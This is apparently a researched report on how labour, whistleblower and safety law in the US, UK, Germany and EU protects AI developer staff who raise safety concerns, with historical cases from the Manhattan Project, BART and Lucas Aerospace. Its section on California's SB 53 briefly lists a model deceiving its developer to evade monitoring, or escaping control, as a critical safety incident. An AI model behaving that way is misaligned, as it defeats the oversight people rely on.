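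A decision to train a looped transformer, or to release a model in March instead of June, looks like a *First National Maintenance* case, in which the employer need not bargain over the decision itself. Replacing researchers with AI agents is harder to classify. If the company mainly wants to save on salaries, a union could demand to bargain before the company goes ahead. If the company wants research that no human team could do, it could describe the change as a new direction for the business. Many employers will have both motives, and the Board has not yet ruled on layoffs caused by AI.

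Unions can negotiate for more than the law guarantees. The Culinary Union in Las Vegas won a contract that obliges employers to bargain over decisions to introduce AI, and the International Longshoremen's Association, a dockworkers' union, won a ban on fully automated technology. AI researchers who are hard to replace might persuade a developer to accept outside testing or a right to refuse certain projects. But a union can't lawfully hold up a contract to force agreement on a subject outside the duty to bargain.

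Dismissal may be the most useful subject for safety staff among those the employer has a duty to bargain over. Under a "just cause" clause, the company would need a good reason to dismiss someone, and an independent arbitrator could decide whether it had one. That would make it safer for staff to object to a launch, even if the union had no say over it.

### Strikes and refusals

Section 7 covers strikes, but under the Supreme Court's Mackay Radio decision (1938), an employer may hire permanent replacements for people who strike over pay or conditions. The strikers go on a priority list for rehiring, but they may have no job to go back to when the strike ends. This risk matters most to staff who are easy to replace or whose visas depend on their jobs. People who strike over an employer's unfair labour practices, however, are entitled to their jobs back.

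Staff who strike over a product decision may have no legal protection against dismissal. In a footnote to Eastex, the Supreme Court said that the permissible form of an activity may depend on its purpose. It quoted a law professor who considered matters outside the employer's control and found the argument for leaving economic pressure, such as strikes, unprotected more convincing than the argument for leaving all activity over them unprotected. If the Board followed that view, staff might have the right to petition the government about AI policy but not to strike over it.

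Refusing a single task is also legally risky. US labour law generally does not protect a partial strike, in which employees stay at work on full pay and choose which assignments to do. Signers of the proposed pledge who came to work but did only safety projects would therefore have less legal protection than those who walked out. Staff who wanted to refuse one project would do better to negotiate that right in advance.

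### Councils that the company sets up

A developer might prefer to create a staff council itself, but section 8(a)(2) of the Act bars employers from dominating a labour organisation or giving it financial support. Congress wrote the rule to stop companies from using unions they controlled to keep out independent ones. The Act defines a labour organisation broadly, to include any committee in which employees take part and which exists at least partly to deal with the employer over grievances, pay, hours or working conditions.

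In Electromation (1992), the Board applied this rule to committees that a non-union manufacturer had set up to discuss matters such as attendance and pay. It found them unlawful because the company had organised the committees and chosen their subjects, so employees were in effect negotiating with a body the company had created.

A council that discussed only test results and release criteria would probably not count as a labour organisation, so the company could pay for it. But members who spoke up about those subjects might have little protection under section 7. If the council began to negotiate over safety staffing or the treatment of people who object, its members would have a stronger claim to protection, but company funding could make the council illegal. Staff can avoid this problem by setting up the council and paying for it themselves.

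### Agreements between staff at rival companies

Antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. Workers who bargain together also restrict competition, in the labour market, but US law has exempted ordinary union activity since the Clayton Act of 1914. The exemption is strongest when workers seek better terms of employment. It weakens if they join forces with companies or if their real aim is to control competition between products.

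Suppose staff at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to strike if either company built a looped transformer. They would be withholding only their own labour, and under Eastex they could support staff at the other company on matters that affected them as employees. But they would also be trying to stop two competitors from using a particular design. A court could reasonably treat the agreement as a limit on the product, and courts have not yet tested the labour exemption from antitrust law on an agreement of this kind.

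If the two chief executives had encouraged the deal because they couldn't lawfully make it themselves, the staff would be in a much weaker position. Recognised unions that negotiated with both employers over working conditions would have a firmer claim to the exemption than an informal group. But the unions would also have to stay closer to working conditions, so they would be less suited to an agreement about model design.

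### The NLRB in 2025 and 2026

All these American rights depend on the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which couldn't decide cases for most of 2025. President Trump removed a Board member, Gwynne Wilcox, in January 2025, leaving the Board without the three members it needs to rule (Haraden, *The Uncertain Future of the NLRB*, 2026). Two new members took office in January 2026. Republicans have held three of the four occupied seats since August, according to The Legal 500's *New NLRB Initiatives Signal Shifting Enforcement Priorities Under GC Carey* (2026). That gives them the three votes the Board traditionally requires to overturn precedent.

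*Further Guidance Regarding General Counsel Priorities* (Carey, 2026) lists precedents that the current general counsel, Crystal Carey, has asked the Board to reverse or intends to challenge. Several matter to AI staff. Under McLaren Macomb (2023), an employer breaks the law merely by offering a severance agreement with broad terms that would make the employee give up section 7 rights. Departing staff can use that ruling to argue against some nondisparagement clauses. Under Stericycle (2023), the Board presumes that a workplace rule is unlawful if it tends to discourage protected activity, and an overly broad confidentiality policy could be such a rule.

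Carey also wants to reverse Cemex (2023), which makes it easier for unions to win recognition. Under that ruling, when most staff support a union, their employer must either recognise it or promptly ask for an election. If the employer then breaks the law in a way that undermines the election, the Board can order it to bargain. She would also reverse Miller Plastic (2023), which concerned a worker fired in March 2020 after he questioned his employer's Covid precautions and its decision to stay open. The employer called his complaints individual "griping", but the judge found they were concerted. A stricter test for concerted activity would give less protection to a researcher who speaks up first, before colleagues have openly joined her.

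For now, Carey has told regional offices to keep applying existing law. She says her main priority is the backlog, and that staff have finished investigating 9,247 of the cases pending when she took office. This should help employees who file charges, whatever she thinks of the precedents. But the Legal 500 article points out that nobody can review a general counsel's decision not to prosecute.

On 23 September 2026, in Lion Elastomers, the Board restored a 2020 test for employees who behave abusively during protected activity. The National Law Review's *NLRB Reinstates Wright Line Framework for Employee Misconduct During Protected Activity* explains that employers can punish the abuse if they show they would have done the same had it happened outside protected activity. The majority said it was only recognising the effect of an earlier court ruling. David Prouty, the Board's only Democrat,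 replied that his colleagues were using that ruling to overturn precedent, according to the National Law Review's *The First Domino Falls* (2026).

The Board's independence from the president is also in doubt. In Trump v. Slaughter (June 2026), the Supreme Court struck down the rule that the president needed a good reason to remove members of the Federal Trade Commission. The law firm Proskauer's *What the Supreme Court's Slaughter Decision Means for the NLRB* concludes that the similar rule for the NLRB will probably be struck down too. A federal appeals court in Washington had already ruled against the NLRB's version in December 2025, according to Mondaq's *The NLRB In April 2026* (2026).

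Even a working Board is slow. Reed and Gunnersen lost their case in April 2004, nearly two years after their phone call. A researcher who won after that long might be reinstated only after the company had released the model she was worried about and several successors. The legal right is still useful as a deterrent, but staff would be unwise to rely on the Board to protect them during a dispute.

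### The United Kingdom

If a British employer refuses to recognise a union, the union can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, a public body that can order recognition for a defined bargaining unit if enough of its workers support the union. The order obliges the employer to bargain over pay, hours and holidays. The union would need the employer's agreement to negotiate over model releases or safety staffing.

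Unions may call strikes over a wider range of matters than employers must bargain over. An employer normally cannot sue a union for losses caused by a strike if there is a "trade dispute" and the union has followed the rules on ballots and notice. A trade dispute must be between workers and their own employer and must relate wholly or mainly to matters on a statutory list, which includes terms and conditions, dismissal, discipline and the allocation of work.

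Under the "wholly or mainly" test, a court might well decide that a strike to stop an AI developer from selling to an army was mainly political. The union would have a better case if it disputed whether the employer could require union members to work on the army contract. This distinction matters to the union campaign at Google DeepMind. The immunity doesn't cover sympathy strikes, so a British union could not safely call out staff at one developer to support a strike at another.

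The Employment Rights Act 2025 made organising easier but did not extend compulsory bargaining to product decisions. It relaxed some rules on strike ballots and notice, and created a right for unions to seek access to workplaces. The access rules took effect on 30 October 2026. According to ITPro's *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*, the union Prospect then announced a deal that lets it contact Google's UK employees online and hold sessions in the company's offices, including King's Cross in London. It had made a similar agreement covering 5,000 staff at Meta.

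Google said it had made the deal to comply with the new law and preserve its direct dialogue with staff. The deal gives the union access but not recognition, and Google has not agreed to bargain. The union can use that access to try to recruit the members it would need to apply for recognition.

### Germany

German employees have more formal influence over management than employees in the other two countries, mainly through works councils, which are staff bodies with powers set by statute. Staff can elect one in any workplace with at least five permanent employees, but senior executives have no vote. The employer pays the council's costs, which section 8(a)(2) could make illegal in the US.

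On many subjects the council can only demand information or consultation. For example, the employer must tell it about planned changes to technology and working methods and discuss their effects on staff. Before dismissing anyone, the employer must tell the council why and hear its response. A dismissal without this consultation is void, but the council's objection alone does not usually prevent a dismissal.

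In larger companies, the council can refuse to approve a hire or transfer on grounds listed in the statute, and the employer then has to ask a labour court to override the refusal. The council's strongest powers cover subjects such as working-time schedules, workplace health rules and technical systems that can monitor employees. The employer can't act on these until the council agrees or a conciliation board settles the matter.

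A works council at an AI developer could therefore block software that recorded how researchers used the company's internal models, at least until the conciliation board ruled. If managers planned a reorganisation large enough to harm a substantial part of the workforce, the council could insist on negotiations first and obtain compensation for the people affected, but it could not ultimately stop the reorganisation.

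A German works council may receive information about the company's production and investment plans, but it can't veto a model's design or release date. German law also bars works councils from calling strikes. Unions can call them, but only for aims that a collective agreement could settle. A union could strike for an agreement that protects researchers from dismissal if they refuse dangerous work, but it would be on weak legal ground if it struck to keep a model off the market.

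## Whistleblower law: who is protected, and for what

When the National Labor Relations Board ruled against the two nursing home workers who had reported the heat, the majority suggested that a state whistleblower law might help them. An employee can usually rely on such a law even if she acts alone and her complaint has nothing to do with her own working conditions. But her protection depends on what kind of wrongdoing she reports and whom she tells, and AI safety staff can easily fail to meet either requirement.

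### Dangers that break no law

The United States has no single whistleblower law. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that the federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers only government employees, and that other federal statutes protect private-sector staff who report particular kinds of wrongdoing. Most state laws protect only reports of lawbreaking. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that these laws didn't help them, because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

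Suppose an OpenAI employee had realised in June 2026 that something like the July attack on Hugging Face was possible, and had warned a government agency. It is unclear whether she would have had any protection, because a weak test environment does not necessarily break any law.

Employers have a reason to prefer the narrower rule. A court can decide whether a company broke a law, but researchers disagree widely about how dangerous AI models are, and a broad rule could let staff disclose company secrets based on a disputed forecast. Sayidali and colleagues reply that federal employees have been able to report a "substantial and specific danger" for decades, so courts already have experience with the standard.

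Legislators can narrow the gap by protecting reports of danger directly. They can also impose safety duties on developers, so that ignoring a danger becomes illegal and staff can report it under ordinary whistleblower law. California has done some of both.

### California's SB 53

SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun training a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties.

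Under California's SB 53, only a "covered employee" is protected when reporting a danger that breaks no law. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, this employee must be "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include a loss of control over a model that results in injury. FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code* also lists a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception.

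LawAI thinks the definition probably covers most staff whose work relates to safety. A court could read it to include information security staff or to exclude part of the safety team. It does not cover contractors or outside evaluators. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted.

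The covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

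A researcher whose test shows that a model can help someone make a contagious virus could probably meet this standard, since an outbreak could easily harm more than 50 people. A researcher who finds that a model's written reasoning has become less readable would have more difficulty. She may believe that this makes a disaster more likely, but she would have to connect it to a single incident of the required size. LawAI also notes that a cyberattack directed by a human doesn't count, however large.

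According to the list reproduced on FindLaw, a covered employee may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, anyone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The developer may not use a contract or policy to stop her. Journalists and outside assessors are not on the list, and LawAI doubts that "federal authority" includes members of Congress. The attorney general also has no clear mandate to act on a danger if nobody has broken the law, so a researcher's warning could achieve nothing even if she is protected from retaliation for giving it.

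Large developers must provide an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously if they believe in good faith that such a danger exists or that the company has broken SB 53. The company must give the employee who reported monthly updates on its investigation. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any the employee has accused, so a warning can reach the board even if research managers don't want it to.

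However, protection against retaliation requires reasonable cause, a stricter test than good faith. LawAI warns that someone could use the channel properly, lose her anonymity and have no claim under this part of the law when the company punishes her. If only four people saw a test result, the company may easily guess who reported it, and SB 53 doesn't explicitly forbid the company from trying to find out.

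An employee who sues must show that her report was, more likely than not, a contributing factor in her dismissal or other punishment. The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons independent of her report. A court can issue a temporary injunction if there is reasonable cause to believe that the developer broke the law, and it must consider whether the punishment would discourage colleagues from speaking up. An appeal does not suspend the injunction. If the employee wins, the court can order the developer to pay her legal fees.

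The state can fine a company up to $10,000 per violation, which is 0.002% of $500 million. A developer has more to fear from an injunction, damages and publicity.

Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, California's older whistleblower law, protects all employees who report a suspected breach of law to the government or to a manager. SB 53 expanded what they can report by placing new legal duties on AI developers. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, and they must not make materially false statements about such risks. Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

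If a company's framework promises a biological test before each major release and managers skip it, any employee can report a breach of law without estimating how many people might die. This may prove the most useful part of SB 53 for staff. But the company writes the framework, so it can reduce what staff can report by promising less.

The two California laws could also apply to different parts of the same complaint. Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* describes a lawsuit by an engineer who says xAI fired him after he raised concerns about safety and discriminatory bias in its chatbot, Grok. Bias is not a catastrophic risk under SB 53, but an employee can report it under section 1102.5 if they have reasonable cause to believe it is illegal.

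### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has no whistleblower section. It requires developers to report safety incidents, among other duties, and staff can report breaches under the state's general whistleblower law.

That general law already offers more protection than SB 53. It covers employees and contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if no one has broken the law. LawAI notes that a danger of significant harm to one person can qualify. An employee normally has to make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before going to a public body.

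In 2025, Illinois extended its general Whistleblower Act to cover reports of substantial and specific dangers. Its law on frontier models, SB 315, at least creates further legal duties whose breach staff can report. But neither law is likely to help a researcher who lives and works in San Francisco.

### What federal law already covers

Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (2002) protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, report that narrow readings of the section led to the dismissal of over 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary. Congress extended the protection to employees of subsidiaries in 2010, and the Supreme Court later held that it also covers employees of a listed company's contractors.

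Section 806 could protect a safety researcher at a listed developer if she reported that her employer had told investors a model passed a test it had failed. She would need to reasonably believe that the company was deceiving investors, and a danger to the public would not be enough by itself. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 21F-17 bars companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people from reporting possible securities violations to the SEC. The SEC has enforced this rule against private companies as well as listed ones.

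The Defend Trade Secrets Act (2016) gives people immunity under trade-secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected breach of law. This immunity would not protect a researcher from losing her job over such a report.

Staff at companies with federal contracts may have broader protection. 41 U.S.C. 4712 protects them when they report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They can report it to Congress, certain federal officials or a manager responsible for investigating it. Several AI developers sell to the government, but it is uncertain how closely the danger must relate to the contract.

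### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bipartisan bill that Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced in the U.S. Senate in May 2025, would cover AI staff more directly. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report an "AI violation", meaning a breach of federal law involving AI or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger. It would also protect them when they report security lapses that might let someone steal the most advanced AI technology.

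Employees could report to regulators, law enforcement, the attorney general or Congress, or to a supervisor or someone else in the company with authority to act. The danger would not have to threaten 50 people or arise from a single incident, and employees would need only a reasonable belief. They could not sign away these rights or be forced into private arbitration before seeking relief.

Gitau and colleagues, who support the bill, object to the words "failure to appropriately respond". They argue that an employee would have to show that the danger existed and that the company had handled it badly, while the company could defend itself by pointing to any response, however superficial. They may overstate the burden, since she would need only a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate. The wording also gives companies some credit for dealing with a problem promptly. But she may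 find it hard to form even a reasonable belief if managers don't tell her what they have done.

The bill doesn't cover breaches of state law, although the states have passed most of the rules on AI safety. It also leaves out many outside evaluators, because the developer doesn't pay them or pays only their employer. It doesn't specifically protect visa holders' immigration status.

Successful claimants would get their jobs back, double back pay, and compensation for other losses. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to mention equity explicitly, because courts have not settled how to treat unvested shares. Suppose a researcher who earned $500,000 a year loses one year's pay and $3 million of unvested equity. Double back pay would give her $1 million, so she would be $2.5 million worse off unless she recovered the shares or their value.

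Under the federal AI whistleblower bill, an employee who waited a year to complain would probably be too late. The employee would have to complain to the Labor Department first and could sue if it hadn't decided within 180 days. For these complaints, the bill adopts the procedure of the aviation whistleblower statute, which has a 90-day deadline. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes a six-year period for claims, but the bill applies that limit only to lawsuits.

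In June 2026 Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Legal 500 reports that in late September Grassley tried to pass the whistleblower bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that any one senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November and will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first, alone or as part of another bill. The Democrats, who won both chambers in November, could reintroduce it with Republican support.

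Congress may also change what staff can report. The FRONTIER Act, described in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a revised version would override only less strict state laws. If federal duties replaced SB 53's and Congress didn't pass whistleblower protection with them, staff in California could lose protection for reporting some legal violations that are covered now.

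### The European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive (2019) protects people who report breaches of EU law on certain subjects. The AI Act extended the Directive to breaches of the Act itself from 2 August 2026. To be protected, a person must have reasonable grounds to believe that the information they report is true. Breaches can include conduct that complies with a rule's wording but defeats its purpose.

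The Directive covers only breaches, but this leaves a smaller gap than in American law because the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A researcher whose employer ignores a serious danger can therefore often argue that the company has broken the law. Her argument is weaker if the company uses the model only internally and hasn't put it on the EU market.

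The Directive covers contractors, job applicants and former staff, and protects colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation. A worker can report inside the company or directly to a public authority. She can go public if the authority fails to act in time, or if she reasonably believes there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. She is not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement if her disclosure follows these rules and she had reasonable grounds to think it was necessary to reveal a breach of the law.

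The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, opened a reporting channel in November 2025. People can submit reports and documents anonymously online in any official EU language. They can stay anonymous while the office sends them questions and updates through a secure inbox.

An employee in San Francisco can also use the channel, but European law probably wouldn't stop her American employer from dismissing her for it. An employee in Paris or Dublin would have a much better claim under the national law that implements the Directive.

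### The United Kingdom

The UK's Public Interest Disclosure Act (1998) protects workers who report a danger to someone's health or safety, even if nobody has broken the law. The worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show a past, present or likely future danger.

The word "likely" may exclude some AI risks, because tribunals have read it to mean more probable than not. If a researcher reports that she thinks a model has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, her report might not qualify for protection unless it also reveals a breach of a legal duty or a more probable harm.

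A worker in the UK can most easily gain whistleblower protection by telling her employer. She is also protected if she tells a regulator on an official list and reasonably believes that the information is substantially true and within that regulator's remit. The list includes regulators for data protection and workplace safety, but the UK has no general AI regulator.

Wider disclosures must meet more conditions. The worker must not act for personal gain, and the disclosure must be reasonable in all the circumstances. Usually, she must also have already told her employer or a listed regulator, or have good reason to fear retaliation or the destruction of evidence. The conditions are looser for an exceptionally serious problem. An employer cannot use a contract to prevent a disclosure that the Act protects.

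### Nuclear and aviation workers

Nuclear and aviation staff have had their own whistleblower statutes for much longer. Section 211 of the US Energy Reorganization Act covers nuclear workers. The aviation statute, AIR21, originally covered airlines and their contractors. Congress extended it to aircraft manufacturers in 2020, after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

These statutes also focus largely on violations of law, and nuclear and aviation regulators have detailed safety rules. A mechanic who sees an airline skip an inspection can usually identify the rule it has broken. Copying the nuclear or aviation statute would therefore help AI staff less than it helps workers in those industries, unless the government also adopted detailed safety rules for AI.

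| Law | Time to complain | What each side must prove | Getting the job back |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear statute | 180 days | The employee must show that the report contributed to the punishment. The employer must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted anyway. | Interim reinstatement possible after a hearing |
| US aviation statute | 90 days | Same as nuclear | Interim reinstatement possible before a hearing |
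| California's SB 53 | None stated; probably three years for a lawsuit | Same as nuclear | Temporary injunction possible |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Probably 90 days | Same as nuclear | Reinstatement if the employee wins; interim order probably possible, as in aviation |
| EU Directive | Set by national law | Once the employee shows that she reported and suffered harm, the employer must justify its action. | Interim relief under national law |
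| UK Act | Traditionally three months; a 2025 law provides for six | For dismissal, the report must be the main reason. The employer normally has to show its reason. | A tribunal can order it, but an employer can refuse and pay more |

The American test is fairly generous to employees. In a 2024 Sarbanes-Oxley case that used the same burden of proof, the Supreme Court held that an employee doesn't have to prove that the employer meant to retaliate. The UK test is harder to meet for dismissals, because a report that played only a minor part in the decision is not enough.

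Interim reinstatement could put a dismissed safety researcher back at work before a model launches. Under the US aviation whistleblower statute, the Labor Department can order it once investigators find reasonable cause to believe the employer retaliated, and an employer's objection does not suspend the order. But judges have disagreed about whether courts can enforce such interim orders under Sarbanes-Oxley, which borrows the aviation procedure. In the UK, a whistleblower has seven days after dismissal to ask a tribunal to keep her contract in force until it decides the case.

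### A test result sent to an outside assessor

Suppose a safety researcher finds that an unreleased model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. She tells her managers, who think the test exaggerates the risk and keep the launch date. She then privately sends the result, without permission, to an outside assessor, an independent organisation that checks the developer's safety claims. The company dismisses her for breaking its confidentiality rules.

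In California she is probably a covered employee, and she has reasonable cause to fear a catastrophic risk. SB 53 clearly protects her warning to her managers, but not her email to the assessor, who is not a permitted recipient. She could still sue, arguing that the earlier warning contributed to her dismissal. The company would then have to prove that it would have dismissed her for the email alone. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI gave a similar reason for dismissing three safety researchers in 2026, and that the researchers dispute it. Her case would be much stronger if colleagues had sent similar results to outsiders and kept their jobs.

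New York's general law would protect her warning to a supervisor but not her email to a private assessor. Federal law offers no clear protection for the email either. The SEC's rule covers reports to the SEC, trade-secret immunity covers disclosures to government officials and lawyers, and the contractor statute has its own list of recipients. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would have the same gap if Congress passed it, although it would protect her if she sent the result to a member of Congress.

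It is doubtful whether EU law protects her. The assessor is not a public authority, and a private email does not make the information public, so the rules on public disclosure don't obviously cover it either. If the danger were imminent, she might have a stronger claim after publishing the result than after showing it confidentially to an expert. That would be odd, because publication could also help someone make the virus.

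UK law gives her the best argument, because its rules on wider disclosures don't restrict who can receive them. She had already told her employer and did not profit from the email, and a tribunal might think it more reasonable to consult a specialist than to call a newspaper. But she would still have to show that the harm was likely and that sharing confidential information was reasonable, so her protection is doubtful.

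Section 211 also protects workers who assist an action to carry out the purposes of nuclear safety law. A nuclear worker who sent a comparable safety finding to an outside assessor might argue that she was doing this, but that argument would be uncertain. The aviation statute covers information given to the employer or the federal government, so an aviation worker would have no clear protection for a report to a private assessor.

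Legislators could add approved assessors to the list of recipients. Developers would object that assessors don't answer to the public, and that a leaked virus test could itself be dangerous. But an assessor may understand the result much better than a state attorney general's office, and approval could depend on following strict security rules.

A developer can solve much of the problem without waiting for a new law by authorising staff in advance to report certain results to a named assessor. In the UK, a disclosure to an outsider under a procedure the employer has authorised counts as a disclosure to the employer. The EU Directive allows a company to let an outside organisation run its internal reporting channel. In California, SB 53 still wouldn't list the assessor as a recipient, but the company would find it hard to claim the researcher had broken its rules.

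## Case histories: engineers and scientists who organised

In 1971, three railway engineers in California took their concerns to a member of their employer's board and lost their jobs. A researcher who sends a worrying test result to an outside assessor today has little more legal certainty than they had. Other technical staff have organised through a scientists' federation, a committee of shop stewards and a recognised union. Some achieved a lot, but none gained lasting control over what they were building.

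### The atomic scientists, 1945 and 1946

Scientists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs for the US government, first organised over how the bombs should be used. On 1 June 1945 the Interim Committee, which advised President Truman on the bomb, concluded that the US should use it against Japan as soon as possible and without warning, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). The physicist Arthur Compton, who thought scientists should take part in such decisions, briefed staff at the project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago the next day. Seven of them formed a committee under James Franck and finished a report in nine days.

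Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) warned in *The Franck Report* that other countries might have nuclear bombs within ten years. They expected a surprise attack on Japan to set off an arms race, which they thought only international control could stop. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2012) writes in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)* that they wanted the US to demonstrate the bomb before using it on a city. Franck took the report to Washington, but the Interim Committee confirmed its decision on 21 June. In July, 70 project scientists signed an unsuccessful petition against using the bomb by Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's committee.

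The scientists had very little leverage. The first bombs were almost ready, so the government could use them even if everyone who objected stopped work. Wartime secrecy also kept the scientists from taking their case to Congress or the newspapers.

The physicist Giovanni Rossi Lomanitz worked on research related to atomic weapons at the Radiation Laboratory in Berkeley, California, and tried to organise his colleagues, as he recalled in *Interview of G. Rossi Lomanitz* (Mullet, 2001). The Army drafted him in 1943. Lomanitz, David Bohm and Bernard Peters had joined the Federation of Architects, Engineers, Chemists and Technicians, a union with Communist backing. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History reports that they later lost the security clearances they needed for the weapons project because of this organising and their Communist Party activity. It is hard to separate the union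 from the politics, but a government that controls clearances can remove organisers without discussing their demands.

The scientists' position improved after the war. In October 1945 Truman backed the May-Johnson bill, which would have put atomic energy under a commission of military and civilian experts. People who broke its secrecy rules could have faced ten years in prison, according to the American Physical Society. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, argued that only government control could prevent misuse. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, several leading physicists, including Enrico Fermi and (with misgivings) Robert Oppenheimer, found the bill acceptable. But many of the scientists at Chicago and at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, objected to military control and wanted to exchange research freely again.

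Local groups of scientists formed the Federation of Atomic Scientists in November 1945, and it had nearly 2,500 members by 1948, according to FAS's *Our History*. The scientists lobbied Congress, wrote for the press and recruited a Chicago law professor, Edward Levi, to criticise the bill. TIME's *The Atomic Age* reported that a House committee "flooded with scientists' protests" had started to overhaul the bill, and that some scientists talked of breaking the Army's security rules to force a showdown.

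Truman withdrew his support, and in December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a substitute bill that gave control to a civilian commission. Groves objected to its weak security provisions and to civilian custody of the weapons. Congress still passed the bill in July 1946.

The federation calls its own role instrumental, and it probably made a difference, although some legislators also disliked the first bill. The scientists had to compromise, since the new law added a military liaison committee and required the FBI to investigate anyone who wanted access to secret research. International control, which the Franck committee had cared about most, was never established.

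AI staff could follow the atomic scientists' example most closely by campaigning over a bill. After Hiroshima the scientists were famous, legislators needed them to explain the technology, and the May-Johnson bill gave them a specific text to oppose. The bill also threatened their freedom to do research, so opposing it served both their principles and their interests. For AI staff who hold shares in their employer, the two sometimes conflict.

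### The BART engineers, 1971 to 1975

Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART) was a public agency building an automated railway around San Francisco. It paid a consortium of engineering firms to direct the work, and Westinghouse to build the equipment that would drive the trains. Holger Hjortsvang, a systems engineer at BART, believed neither BART nor the consortium could supervise Westinghouse properly.

Unger (1973), in *Max Blankenzee, Robert Bruder, and Holger Hjortsvang*, reports that Hjortsvang wrote his managers five memos, at least one as early as 1969. In one he predicted that once the whole system was running, a failure would stop a train every three and a half hours. Blankenzee, a programmer analyst, wrote similar memos, and his managers warned him not to become a "troublemaker". Bruder, an electrical engineer in another section, objected to poor supervision of testing and to opening dates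 he considered unrealistic.

The three engineers had agreed to act together, without the backing of a union or committee. Late in 1971 they bypassed their managers and went to Daniel Helix, one of BART's 12 directors. Helix gave the board a report on the problems and then told the press. In February 1972 the board heard both sides at a public meeting and voted to support management, by ten to two in most accounts. Managers then worked out who had gone to Helix. In early March they told the three to resign or be fired. The engineers refused to resign, and BART dismissed them without giving written reasons.

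Friedlander reports that Hjortsvang later said the general manager had accused the engineers of disloyalty. BART refused to explain the dismissals publicly. Its managers could fairly have complained that the engineers had approached a director in secret and then, as Unger acknowledges, falsely denied it. BART responded to a critical state report on the system by insisting that safety would always be its "primary consideration".

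Bruder belonged to the California Society of Professional Engineers and had telephoned its president just before the board meeting. The society investigated, decided that the three had acted in the public interest and sent its findings to the state Senate in June 1972. One of the society's chapters circulated a petition asking the legislature to investigate the railway. The legislature's analyst then found several cases of mismanagement, and a panel of distinguished engineers broadly confirmed what the three had said.

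On 2 October 1972, three weeks after BART opened to passengers, the automatic control failed and a train ran off the end of the track at Fremont station, injuring several passengers. The accident showed that the engineers had been right to worry about the equipment, though their proposals might not have prevented this failure.

The engineers sued BART for $885,000. In January 1975 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), an international professional body, filed a brief supporting them. The IEEE asked the court to rule that every engineer's contract includes an unwritten duty to protect public safety, and that an employer breaks the contract by firing someone for carrying it out. Shortly afterwards BART offered to settle, reportedly for $75,000. The engineers accepted because they needed money and because their false denial had weakened their case, so the court never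 ruled on the IEEE's argument.

The professional societies were much more successful at getting the trains investigated than at helping the engineers who had raised the alarm. The chapter's petition did not mention the dismissals, and the California society considered going to court for the engineers but never did. The societies also depended on BART being a public body, which state legislators had good reason to investigate. A private AI developer has no such obvious overseer, and AI research has no professional society with a comparable role in public safety.

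In one respect, safety staff at large AI developers in California are better off than the BART engineers, who had to improvise a route to the board. SB 53 gives these staff an official one, and using it would also spare them from having to lie to their managers about how the board found out.

### The Lucas Plan, 1976

Staff at Lucas Aerospace, a British manufacturer of aircraft components, wanted their company to make different products, whereas the atomic scientists and the BART engineers wanted safer ways of handling a technology. Shop stewards, who represent union members in the workplace, had formed a "combine committee" across the company's many sites. According to Mc Loughlin's *Socially Useful Production in the Defence Industry*, the committee was reacting to about 5,000 redundancies and accused managers of lobbying for military orders ahead of civilian work.

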